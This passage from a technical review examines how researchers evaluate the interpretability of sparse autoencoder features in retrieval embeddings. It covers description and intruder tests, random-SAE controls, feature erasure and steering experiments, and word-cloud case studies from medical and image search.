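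### Predicting activations from a description

Bouchacourt and Brison used a description test on their SAE for medical search, which has 3,072 features, 64 of them active on each text. For each feature, they gave the language model MedGemma the five passages and five queries that activate the feature most strongly, and two passages that don't activate it. MedGemma wrote a topic, a short description and up to ten keywords. It described one feature as reacting to texts "about bone tissue, bone regeneration, bone remodeling, and bone cells".

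In a second step, MedGemma received only the description and a new text, and estimated the probability that the feature was active. Each feature was tested on up to three new texts where it was among the 20 most active features and up to three where it was inactive. None of these texts came from an article that had supplied an example. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the correct answers, averaged over features. It is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect ones.

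Bouchacourt and Brison wrote all the descriptions from CURE, the collection they trained the SAE on, and reused them unchanged on five other medical collections. They also tried replacing each description with either a list of words that are common in the feature's strongest texts and rare elsewhere, or the example texts themselves. The last column of the table gives results with each coordinate of the original dense embedding used as a feature.

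| Collection | SAE, written description | SAE, word list | SAE, raw examples | Dense coordinates, written description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.308 | 0.210 |
| MIRIAD | 0.334 | 0.313 | 0.216 | 0.202 |
| Bioinformatics | 0.290 | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Medical Sciences | 0.286 | 0.281 | 0.173 | 0.086 |
| NFCorpus | 0.257 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.149 |
| Biology | 0.226 | 0.235 | 0.142 | 0.052 |

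A correlation of 0.44 is well above chance but far from reliable. Given one text that activates a feature and one that doesn't, MedGemma gave the active text the higher probability about 74% of the time on CURE and 62–68% on the other collections. These figures leave out the rarest features, because Bouchacourt and Brison scored only features active on at least five passages and five queries, which on CURE left 2,379 of the 3,072.

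The dense coordinates did worse on every collection, which is good evidence that the SAE's features are easier to describe. The comparison is not quite even, because a dense coordinate is almost never exactly zero, so "inactive" can't mean the same for both. Sparsity doesn't explain the whole difference. Bouchacourt and Brison trained another model with the same contrastive loss, but they didn't limit how many dimensions could be active or give it more dimensions than the original embedding. With written descriptions it scored 0.317 on CURE, nearly halfway from the dense coordinates' 0.210 to the SAE's 0.440. With word lists it got only about a quarter of the way.

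The word lists did almost as well as the written descriptions, so most features seem to follow topics that a few typical words can identify. For the bone feature, the list is "bone", "osteomyelitis", "cells", "bone grafts" and "recognised". MedGemma may often have succeeded just by finding the listed words in the new text.

Unlike an intruder test, a description test can detect a wrong description. For example, a judge relying on the description "pandemic impact" would wrongly predict that this feature is inactive on the query about kidney stones, which would lower the score. A better description could raise the score without any change to the feature.

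### Scoring features without descriptions

Paulo and Belrose object to description tests because a low score can come from an incoherent feature, a poor description or a weak judge. They also question whether every interpretable feature has a meaning that fits into a sentence. In their view, a feature is interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, even if the person can't explain the difference.

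They tested this with intruders, using SAEs trained on the internal activations of a small language model, SmolLM2. The features of these SAEs are active on individual tokens rather than whole texts. In each trial, the judge saw four short excerpts that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and one that doesn't, with random tokens marked. The four excerpts came from the same tenth of the feature's range of activations, so in some trials all four activated it only weakly.

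The two researchers took the test on 105 features and found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. When the excerpts came from the strongest tenth, their accuracy was 78%. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

Paulo and Belrose also compared these human scores with description tests. When a language model used a description to predict whether an excerpt activates the feature, its accuracy across features had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. When it judged whether a marked token activates the feature, the correlation was 0.77. Researchers can't mark a token when testing retrieval embeddings, because an embedding has one activation for the whole text. Bouchacourt and Brison's test therefore resembles the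 excerpt test, which agreed less with the human scores.

A method that needs less compute replaces the language model with a small embedding model. It compares a new excerpt with some that activate the feature and some that don't, and checks whether the new excerpt is closer to the group it belongs to. The resulting scores correlated with human scores at 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose trained the embedding model for a similar task, but at only 0.42 without that training.

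### How much depends on the judge

The smallest language model that Paulo and Belrose tried, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time. If it had been the only judge, most features would have looked meaningless.

Bouchacourt and Brison found a similar effect when they gave the same descriptions and texts to other small models. On CURE, the correlation was 0.482 with Gemma 3 4B and 0.360 with Qwen 2.5 3B, compared with 0.440 with MedGemma. On Biology, it was 0.256 with Gemma and 0.117 with Qwen, compared with 0.226 with MedGemma. Five clinicians reached 0.81, though on a sample of the highest-scoring features. The correlation therefore depends on the judge and the description as well as the feature, so it is more useful for comparing features under one judge than as an absolute grade.

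The weakness of the judge may also explain why raw examples did so badly, even though the other descriptions contain nothing that the examples don't. Given raw examples, a small model has to read up to twelve texts and work out the theme before it can make a prediction. Qwen was an exception on CURE, where it did slightly better with raw examples (0.382) than with written descriptions. The judges also agreed with one another less when using raw examples.

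Language models can also be sensitive to how a test presents the texts. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an intruder test with five excerpts from proteins. The judge found the intruder 28% of the time when it came first in the list and 40% when it came last. The researchers shuffled the list, which prevents this from favouring some features over others if there are enough trials. Some of the intruders also activated the feature being tested. For one feature this happened in 22 of 24 trials, so the judge's wrong answers were weak evidence of whether the feature was coherent.

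### Weak activations and broad descriptions

Most of a feature's activations are weaker than those on the texts researchers use to describe it. Bouchacourt and Brison ran a version of their test that covered all 64 active features of a text. The table gives the average probability MedGemma assigned on CURE, using written descriptions.

| Feature's rank among those active on the text | Average predicted probability |
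|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.461 |
| 6–10 | 0.326 |
| 11–15 | 0.312 |
| 16–20 | 0.225 |
| 21–30 | 0.190 |
| 31–45 | 0.141 |
| 46–64 | 0.127 |
| Inactive | 0.061 |

The probabilities fall with rank although MedGemma never saw the ranks, so the descriptions carry some information about how strong an activation is as well as whether it occurs. But the probabilities for the weakest active features are much closer to those for inactive features than to those for the strongest. For the correlation of 0.44, a feature counts as active only if it ranks in the top 20. This leaves out more than two thirds of a text's active features, which are the hardest to predict.

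What a feature responds to can also change with how strongly it activates. In another of Paulo and Belrose's tests, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. If the feature only marked whether one thing was present, the judge would have to guess. When four excerpts were from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. In the reverse case it was right only 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong excerpt was a clear example of the theme, while the weak ones had so little in common that one of them looked more out of place.

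A feature looks less interpretable when tested on a random sample of texts than on its best examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports considerably lower description scores for tests that used only random text fragments than for tests that also included the fragments with the strongest activations. The SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. For images, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) shows the ten strongest, ten middle and ten weakest images that activate a feature, so readers can see whether its theme persists.

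Descriptions that are too broad can also score well in a test with equal numbers of active texts and random inactive ones. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about kidney stones, which are one in a thousand, and its description is "kidney disease", which fits one text in a hundred. The description fits every active text and fewer than 1% of the inactive ones, so a perfect judge would be right more than 99% of the time. Yet in the whole collection, only one in ten of the texts that fit the description would activate the feature.

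The remedy is to include inactive texts that are close to the feature's theme, such as texts about kidney failure. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They treat a label based only on selected examples as weak evidence for a feature's meaning, and correct predictions on new active and inactive texts as moderate evidence. For strong evidence, they want difficult negatives, counterexamples and a description that doesn't fit similar features equally well. By this standard, Bouchacourt and Brison's evidence is moderate. Their inactive texts were at least medical, which makes their test harder than one with random web pages and may partly explain why 0.44 looks low.

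### Scores of partly random SAEs

A good score means little unless an SAE that has learned less scores worse. Korznikov and colleagues checked this with a description test on SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini described each of 200 features from up to 15 examples that activated it strongly. For each feature, it then used the description to classify 100 text sequences as active or inactive. Half of the sequences activated the feature, at various strengths, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

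A fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The researchers trained another SAE whose feature directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, and it scored 0.88. They conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

However, this SAE was still partly trained. Its encoder could learn freely, and a cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A description test depends only on which texts activate a feature, and the encoder determines that. Korznikov and colleagues also tried an SAE whose encoder weights stayed random while it learned only the thresholds and the feature directions. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The test can therefore detect a bad activation pattern, but it can barely detect whether the SAE has found the right directions.

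Another control randomises the model rather than the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of several sizes with random weights. In many settings, the description scores were similar to those for trained models. This may be partly because text has structure before a model learns anything from it. Even a random network can give the same word similar internal vectors each time, so a feature can be active on just that word, which makes it easy to describe.

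Neither Park and colleagues nor Bouchacourt and Brison compared their scores with those of a partly random SAE. The low scores of the dense coordinates show that the medical features are easier to describe than the coordinates are. But any sparse code might have provided some of this improvement, so the scores don't show how much of it required learning the right directions.

### Features of image embeddings

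Both steps of a description test also work with images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, gives a vision-language model a grid of the nine images that activate a feature most strongly, along with their activations, and has it complete a sentence about what the feature detects. One of the resulting descriptions was "white and brown dogs".

Researchers who study CLIP often use a measure that needs no description, the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

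$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n\,a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n\,a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings in a separate model, DINOv2. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on two photos of dogs and 0.2 on a photo of a boat. If the dog photos have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the boat photo, the score is 0.60. If the activation on the boat photo rises to 1, the score drops to 0.33. Weak activations on unrelated images therefore lower the score, but less than strong ones do.

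In an SAE with as many features as CLIP's last layer has neurons, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original neurons, so the advantage was not limited to the highest scorers. Stricter sparsity also raised the scores but worsened reconstruction. With at most one active feature per image, the SAE explained 31% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 75% when up to 50 could be active.

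To check the score, the researchers showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two features and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of comparisons. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8. This supports the score as a measure of how focused a feature's strongest images are, but people didn't see the images that activated the features more weakly.

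Scores from different studies may not be comparable, because they depend on the model used to measure similarity. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that pairs of images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but 0.07 in a newer DINO model. A feature that is equally active on every image doesn't distinguish between images, but it would still score about 0.52 if similarity were measured with CLIP.

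*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how far a feature scores above that uniform level. The paper studies embeddings of places on Earth and compares images of them. Neither raw coordinates nor ICA components scored above the uniform level. SAEs with fixed random directions reached 83–87% of the trained SAEs' score above it. Every trained SAE had a higher average than all three random versions, so learning the directions helped, but most of the score came from having a sparse code. This agrees with what Korznikov and colleagues found for language models.

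Filus and Pokuciński avoid the outside model by comparing images through the SAE itself. For two images that activate a feature, they divide the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one, and average this over many pairs. They expect a feature for bird wings, for example, to often be active together with features for beaks and feathers. For SAEs trained on DINO, the new score's correlation with the monosemanticity score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. But the new score depends on the other features being monosemantic. If several features were all active on both dogs and boats, they would raise one another's scores.

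Both scores also favour features for kinds of objects over features for properties. A *water* dimension might be active on photos of a harbour, a swimming pool and a glass of water on a table. These photos have little else in common, so the dimension would score low, even though a person could name it immediately. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) partly avoids this problem by using labelled images to find features that are active on several categories within one broader concept in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. This makes a general feature easier to recognise, but only if WordNet contains the concept.

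For caption-based photo search, a feature should also mean the same thing in photos and captions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) computes the monosemanticity score separately for images and texts. A feature could score high on both while being active on photos of dogs and captions about boats, and it would then wrongly raise the similarity between those photos and captions.

### Coherent features that may not affect the ranking

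When a system ranks documents by their sparse codes, a feature that is active on passages but never on queries adds nothing to any score, as with *guitar* in the example of the dog on the boat. Park and colleagues' intruder test used only passages, so it could not detect such features. Bouchacourt and Brison excluded them by requiring each feature to be active on at least five queries.

In a medical collection, a feature for medicine in general could also pass both tests, yet barely change the rankings because it adds about the same amount to every passage's score. Conversely, Park and colleagues note that the features active on the most passages tend to be abstract and harder to interpret. Such a feature could still affect many rankings.

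A coherent feature can make retrieval worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss LangSAE, a method that improves search across several languages by removing the parts of an embedding that represent the text's language. A feature active on all French texts and nothing else would do very well on an intruder test and a description test, but it could make an English query match an irrelevant English page better than a French page with the answer.

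## Changing dimensions to see whether the retrieval score depends on them

To find out whether a retrieval score depends on a dimension, researchers change the dimension's value and compute the score again.

### When each dimension's share is exact

If a system ranks by the inner product of the embeddings that people read, nobody needs to run an experiment. Setting dimension $i$ to zero in either embedding lowers the score by exactly $q_ip_i$. For the query "a dog on a boat", the shares are:

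| | dog | boat | water | guitar | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo: dog on a boat | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Photo: dog on a sofa | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Photo: guitarist on a boat | 0 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.43 |

The dimension with the largest share doesn't always decide the ranking. *Dog* supplies 64% of the first photo's score, but it adds the same 0.72 to the score of the photo of the dog on the sofa. The first photo's lead of 0.40 comes entirely from *boat* and *water*. It still ranks first if either one is set to zero, but the two photos tie if both are. Someone who tested one dimension at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered for the ranking.

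Deleting a dimension also shortens the embedding, so the cosine can rise even when the inner product falls. For example, deleting *water* lowers the first photo's inner product with the query but raises its cosine from 0.975 to 0.978, because the photo has more *water* relative to its other values than the query does.

### Why an SAE does not divide the original score

Shares are also exact when a system ranks by SAE codes, but not for the score of the original dense embeddings. To see why, suppose each feature direction $w_i$ has length one, and ignore the decoder's constant. The dense query $q$ is then the weighted sum of its feature directions plus an error $e_q$ that the SAE fails to rebuild, and the same goes for the document $p$. Multiplying the two gives

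$$q\cdot p=\sum_i z_i(q)\,z_i(p)+\sum_{i\neq j}z_i(q)\,z_j(p)\,w_i^\top w_j+\bigl(\hat q\cdot e_p+e_q\cdot\hat p+e_q\cdot e_p\bigr)$$

Only the first sum gives each feature its own share of the score. The second sum comes from overlap between different features. If a query activates "dog" at 0.8, a document activates "puppy" at 0.9, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.5, the pair adds 0.36 to the score even though the texts share no feature. The terms in brackets come from the errors and don't belong to any feature.

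Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both problems for the retriever e5-large-v2, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. Their SAE had 12,288 features, 32 of them active per sentence, and left about 7% of the variance unexplained. The average absolute cosine between two feature directions was 0.041, which is small but higher than the average of about 0.025 for random directions in this space. If a query and a document each have 32 active features, these form 1,024 pairs, at least 992 of them between different features. Many of these pairs' contributions to the retrieval score cancel because some of the cosines are negative, but their sum may still be considerable.

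The effect of removing a feature also depends on which SAE is used. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that in the simple case where all embeddings lie on one line, infinitely many SAEs with different feature directions can rebuild them perfectly. For example, one SAE could rebuild the embedding (1, 0) from a single feature with the direction (1, 0). Another could use two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 0.83. For the query (1, 0), removing the first SAE's feature lowers the score from 1 to 0. Removing one of the second SAE's features lowers it only to 0.5 and leaves the embedding (0.5, 0.67), which points in a different direction from the original.

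### Erasing and retaining shared features

Cai and colleagues avoid part of this problem by editing the original embeddings instead of their reconstructions. Their system, Xetrieval, explains the cosine between a query and a document by listing the features active in both. To test a list $S$, they leave the query alone and edit the document's embedding $z_d$. If the columns of $W_S$ are the directions of the listed features, the projection

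$$\Pi_S(u)=W_S\,(W_S^\top W_S+\lambda I)^{-1}\,W_S^\top u$$

is the part of $u$ that a weighted sum of those directions can reproduce. The tiny constant $\lambda=10^{-6}$ keeps the calculation stable. Erasure removes this part from the embedding, and retention removes everything else:

$$z_d^{\setminus S}=z_d-\Pi_S(z_d-b),\qquad z_d^{S}=b+\Pi_S(z_d-b)$$

Here $b$ is the decoder's constant. After either edit, they rescale the embedding to length one and recompute its cosine with the query. Using the inverse matrix counts overlap among the listed features only once. Overlap with unlisted features is still a problem, because erasing "dog" also removes any part of "puppy" that points in the same direction.

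They tested this on e5-large with seven datasets covering reasoning-heavy questions, encyclopedia questions, dialogue, news, tweets and arguments. For each query, they sampled up to four documents from the 32 with the highest cosine similarity. They compared Xetrieval with an ordinary SAE trained only on original embeddings. Editing more features would remove more of the embedding, so they used the same number for both methods. If the ordinary SAE found $n$ shared features for a query-document pair, they used the $n$ shared features from Xetrieval with the strongest joint activation. As a control, they also edited features that were active in the document but not shared with the query.

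Erasing Xetrieval's shared features lowered the average cosine on all seven datasets, and retaining only those features raised it. Both effects were larger than with the ordinary SAE. The features that weren't shared had the opposite effects.

The directions of these effects are less informative than they seem, because arithmetic alone produces the same pattern when the shares are exact. The photo of the guitarist on a boat has a cosine of 0.37 with the query about the dog. Erasing the shared dimensions *boat* and *water* lowers it to 0. Erasing *guitar*, which the query lacks, raises it to 0.55, because the inner product stays the same while the embedding gets shorter. The result still shows that the SAE's features behave roughly like exact dimensions, which wasn't guaranteed, since the features overlap and the reconstruction has some error.

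The comparison with the ordinary SAE is a better test of whether Xetrieval chooses good features, but it is not quite even, because Xetrieval can pick its $n$ strongest features from a longer list, while the ordinary SAE has to use every feature it found, including weak ones. Taking the ten strongest from each would be fairer. The test also edits the whole list at once, and each text can activate up to 256 features, so a large drop in the cosine doesn't show that every feature on the list contributed to it.

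### Features found through auxiliary views

Xetrieval finds more shared features than an ordinary SAE because it also uses three "auxiliary views" of each document. To create them, Cai and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write a summary of each of 11,796 documents, a description of its purpose, and up to 20 questions with answers. They embedded these texts and trained three small networks to predict the resulting embeddings from the document's own embedding. The trained networks can produce the views of any document without a language model. A feature counts as shared if it is active in the query and in either the document's original embedding or at least one view.

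One of their examples pairs a question about Marx's account of profit with a passage on surplus value. The ordinary SAE's shared features have vague descriptions, such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval's include "Capitalist employment and wage labor" and "Surplus value and capitalist profit". The second of these features is more specific to the question, but it is active only in the views and has a value of zero in the code of the passage's own embedding.

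Such a feature might describe the embedding that the retriever uses. The networks receive only that embedding, so whatever they add about a particular document must come from it. Cai and colleagues also point out that a zero in the code doesn't mean the feature's direction is absent. TopK sets weaker features to zero even if the embedding points partly in their directions.

But a network trained on summaries can also learn what documents of a certain kind usually contain. If most photos of boats show water, the network could predict *water* for a photo of a boat in a dry dock. The feature would then describe a typical boat photo, and the claim that water is present in this one would be false.

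Erasure can help tell these cases apart because the projection acts on the original embedding. If the embedding had no component in a feature's direction, erasing that feature alone would change nothing. But the published averages are over lists that can mix features active in the original embedding with features active only in the views. The ranking by joint activation adds up the values from all four representations, so it favors features active in several of them, and the drop in cosine could come mostly from those features. A more direct test would be to erase only the features found through the views and compare the result with erasing the same number of unrelated directions.

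### Steering retrieval

A cosine can change without affecting the ranking, so other experiments change features and measure retrieval accuracy. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, trained an SAE on embeddings from the retriever BGE. For each query, they found its most active feature, increased that feature in the relevant documents, rebuilt the embeddings and searched again. With larger increases, the mean reciprocal rank rose until it reached 1.0, meaning a relevant document came first for every query. They also edited queries by increasing the feature most active in the relevant documents. This improved accuracy until the edits became too strong.

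The perfect score is weak evidence about the features, because the experiment used the relevant documents both to choose which embeddings to edit and to measure the gain. In the running example, adding 10 to *boat* in the guitarist photo's embedding raises its score from 0.43 to 5.43 and puts it first. The same edit would work on any dimension where the query has a positive value, whatever the dimension meant. The query edits have a related problem, because choosing the right feature required knowing the answer. Kang and colleagues describe the relationship between features and results as "correlational, rather than causal", and say that changing a feature may not have the desired effect.

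Cai and colleagues addressed the objection by using 30% of the queries to choose features and the other 70% to measure accuracy. They scored each feature by counting the relevant training pairs in which it was active in both the query and the document, then subtracting the number of non-relevant pairs in which it was active in both. The 256 or 1,024 highest-scoring features, depending on the dataset, became the "key" features. They then multiplied these features by a factor between 0 and 2 in the codes of all queries and documents, rebuilt the embeddings and searched. They applied the same factor to every document, so the edit could not favor the right answer.

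Weakening the key features reduced accuracy on most datasets, while strengthening them maintained or improved it. Strengthening the same number of other features lowered accuracy. The exception was Signal-1M, a collection of tweets, perhaps because tweets are too short and varied to share many key features.

The split removes the circularity, but the key features may simply be active more often. A feature shared by 400 relevant and 100 non-relevant pairs scores 300, while one shared by 20 relevant pairs and no others scores 20. Setting the more common feature to zero changes the retrieval scores of many more pairs. Removing wacky words from SPLADE had the same problem, and comparing features that are active about equally often would help in both cases.

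Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) used stricter controls in *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They studied query expansion, which adds generated text to a query. Using 2,000 training queries that expansion had helped, they found the features whose activations changed most consistently. They then added a weighted sum of those features' directions to the internal vectors of new queries. They chose the layer, number of features and strength of the edit on separate validation queries. The table gives NDCG@10 for the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

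| Edit to the query | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.35 | 68.06 | 58.44 | 62.83 |
| Selected features | 36.37 | 68.12 | 59.06 | 63.26 |
| Random features | 36.31 | 68.04 | 58.33 | 62.53 |
| Selected features, weights shuffled | 36.21 | 68.03 | 57.87 | 62.20 |
| Selected features, direction reversed | 36.20 | 67.85 | 57.77 | 62.10 |

The selected features did best on all four datasets, and reversing the edit did more harm than using random features. This suggests that retrieval depends on these features, but the gains were tiny. The largest, 0.62 points, was on a dataset with only 43 queries. The controls were also at a disadvantage because they used the layer and strength that suited the selected features. With SimLM, the gains were larger, up to 1.5 points.

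### When an SAE can stand in for the model

Steering experiments often search with embeddings rebuilt by the SAE, so their results apply to the original retriever only if those embeddings are a good substitute for the originals. One way to check this is to search with unedited rebuilt embeddings. When Kang and colleagues did so, the mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO fell from 0.361 to 0.346 with 128 active features per text, and to 0.298 with 32. With 128 features, the SAE therefore preserves most of the information used for ranking.

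Unedited reconstructions are also the right baseline for measuring the effect of an edit, and Cai and colleagues use them in their steering test. Shin and Kim instead compare an edited reconstruction with the original embedding. When they removed the feature "Jumping Activities" from a query about a record for the longest jump, the results shifted toward records in other sports. But a sentence about the long-jump record holder Mike Powell stayed in fourth place, and its cosine rose from 0.8445 to 0.8495. Some of these changes may come from replacing the embedding with its reconstruction rather than from removing the feature.

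An SAE with a low average reconstruction error can still change the rankings for some queries. Suppose a document's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), and two SAEs reconstruct it as (0.5, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.7). Both have the same squared error, but for the query (1, 0), the first gives a score of 0.5 and the second gives the correct score of 0.6.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves a similar result for linear readouts, which predict some property of a text from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Two reconstructions with equal error and equal sparsity can preserve different readouts. An SAE trained to preserve readouts in GPT-2 reduced their distortion by about 11% without increasing the reconstruction error. In this work, each readout can learn new weights for the reconstructed activations, but a query works like a readout with fixed weights, so a retriever would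 need a stricter guarantee.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, also studied language models, replacing the internal vectors at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and letting the remaining layers run as usual. They then derived an upper limit on the original model's prediction loss. The limit is the sum of the loss with reconstructions, the average change in loss that the reconstructions cause, and penalties for limited data and for new texts that need features not seen during calibration. If this limit is lower than the loss from uniform guessing, they count the SAE as preserving enough of the model's behaviour.

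In Llama-3-8B, reconstructions at layers 4 to 16 could not pass this test even with unlimited data, while those at layer 30 passed easily. Passing is a low bar, because the layer 30 reconstruction preserved the model's top prediction only 67% of the time. The layers differed much less in GPT-2. The test evaluates the reconstruction as a whole and does not measure whether individual features are meaningful.

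Llama's early layers were difficult partly because later layers amplified small errors. This can't happen when an SAE rebuilds a retriever's final embedding, because no layers follow. But small errors can still reorder the top documents, which often have nearly equal scores. In the jumping example, the first and fifth results differed by only 0.005 in cosine similarity.

Another approach is to change the retriever and explain the change. *IMRNNs* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2026) adds small networks that adjust query and document embeddings to each other. It describes each adjustment by the tokens whose vectors are most similar to it, such as "Peso" and "Mexico" for one relevant document. These tokens may explain why the new score differs from the old one, but not the old score itself.

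### What interventions leave open about names

Erasure, retention and the accuracy tests don't use feature descriptions, so they can support the use claim for a feature or group of features even if the descriptions are completely wrong.

Changing a feature tests its description only if someone compares the description with the results. Kang and colleagues did this for queries that have more than one kind of answer. For "What is the primary focus of a university education?", strengthening a feature described as "employment, salary, wages, jobs, bonuses" raised the number of related documents in the top five from two to three. Across ten such examples from two retrievers, the number rose in nine and stayed at zero in one. They did not try unrelated features for comparison. The new results weren't always useful. For a query about what influences people who buy eyewear, strengthening a feature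 about vision and eye care brought up a text about the best time of day for an eye exam.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a more systematic test on abstracts of astronomy and machine-learning papers. For 50 queries in each field, they set one active feature to zero and activated an inactive one. A language model acting as judge was given the top ten papers from before and after the edit and had to pick the changed features from five descriptions. For comparison, another language model rewrote the query's text to make the same changes. When both methods had changed the query's embedding by the same moderate amount, the judge was about 20% more accurate with the feature edits. If the features' descriptions had been swapped, the judge would have picked the wrong ones.

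The test used only features whose descriptions had scored above 0.9 in a description test, so it shows what the best-described features can do. Strong edits also tended to activate related features, which makes it harder to attribute the new results to one feature's description. Strengthening an inactive feature adds its direction to the query. This shows which papers lie in that direction, but the feature was not part of the original code. Only setting an active feature to zero tests both its description and its use in the original query. Even then, a description that is somewhat too broad could be the best of the five options.

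## What case studies of single inputs can show

In a case study, researchers list the strongest dimensions of one photo or text and compare them with what a person can see or read there. To explain a match, they also multiply the query's and the target's activations on each dimension and list the largest products. The two lists can differ. For example, *guitar* is the strongest dimension of the guitarist photo but adds nothing to its score for "a dog on a boat".

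### VDR's word clouds

Zhou and colleagues show VDR's embeddings of photos as word clouds, in which a larger font means a higher value. In their main examples, the largest words fit what the photos show.

They also made clouds for parts of a photo. VDR normally gives each token its largest response among all 49 patches. For a region $S$, they took the largest response among only the patches in that region:

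$$V_S(x)_t=\max_{i\in S}\,\mathrm{elu1p}(u_{i,t})$$

Here $u_{i,t}$ is the response of patch $i$ to token $t$. In one photo, "train" stood out for one group of patches and "bay" for another. This is better evidence than a single word cloud, because a model that recognised only the scene as a whole would give both regions the same words. But it doesn't prove that the pixels of the train produced the word "train", because the image encoder is a transformer, which lets patches exchange information before the last layer computes their responses. Painting over the train and encoding the photo again would be a more direct test.

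A third example shows why a caption matches a photo of a cat and a book. The strongest words in the photo's embedding include "book" and "cat", while "reading" and "sleeping" are strong in the caption's. A word cloud shows the product of each word's two weights, which is how much that word adds to the match score.

Product clouds represent the score accurately, but they can make a bad embedding look good. Suppose the photo's values on *dog*, *boat*, *water* and *guitar* are random numbers, such as 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9. Multiplying them by the query's values gives 0.24, 0.35, 0.08 and 0. The cloud would show "boat", "dog" and a small "water", which looks like a sensible explanation only because of the query's values.

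Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a similar effect in saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a classifier. Some of these maps multiply each pixel's value by the classifier's sensitivity to it. When the researchers replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting from the top layers, the outline of a bird stayed visible in such maps, but the correlation between the maps' original and new signed values fell to zero almost immediately. The outline came from the photo, so it was little evidence of what the classifier had learned.

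### Ducks, dogs and a giraffe

Zhou and colleagues deserve credit for also printing failures. An appendix shows 16 more photos, eight that their experts judged successful and eight where the encoder did not perform as expected. The encoder mistook ducks for squirrels in one photo and dogs for bears in another, probably because the animals looked alike. The tokenizer splits "giraffe" into three pieces, and the cloud for a photo of a giraffe contains "gi" but not the other two, so a reader who doesn't know about the tokenizer wouldn't understand what "gi" refers to.

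The duck photo shows that a dimension's value can indicate something that isn't in the photo, but more photos are needed to tell whether the dimension has the wrong name. If *squirrel* is active on squirrels and rarely on anything else, the name is right and the encoder made an error on this photo. If it is active on most ducks, the name is misleading.

A cloud can describe the system accurately even if it describes the photo badly. If the duck photo really has a high value on *squirrel*, a search for squirrels may return it and a search for ducks may miss it, and the cloud would help someone find out why.

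### Two medical queries

Bouchacourt and Brison compared pairs of passages that their system retrieved for the same query. For each pair, they printed the four features that differ most. Because their system ranks by the sparse codes, multiplying a feature's value in the query by its value in the passage gives its exact share of the score.

The first query was about the impact of kidney stones on quality of life. Passage A, which ranked first, reports that repeated stone episodes worsen quality of life. Passage B, which ranked sixth, is about a questionnaire for patients with a different disease, some of whom had been treated for kidney stones. The dataset labels Passage A "highly relevant" and Passage B "not relevant".

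| Feature | Query | Passage A | Passage B | Share of A's score | Share of B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.184 |
| kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 | 0.244 | 0.171 |
| kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.031 | 0 |

The four features make up 77% of A's score and 76% of B's, which implies scores of about 0.77 and 0.56. They account for most of A's lead (0.17 of 0.21). But about a seventh of the lead comes from "pandemic impact", whose description fits neither the query nor passage A. The ranking is right, and the rest of the explanation makes sense.

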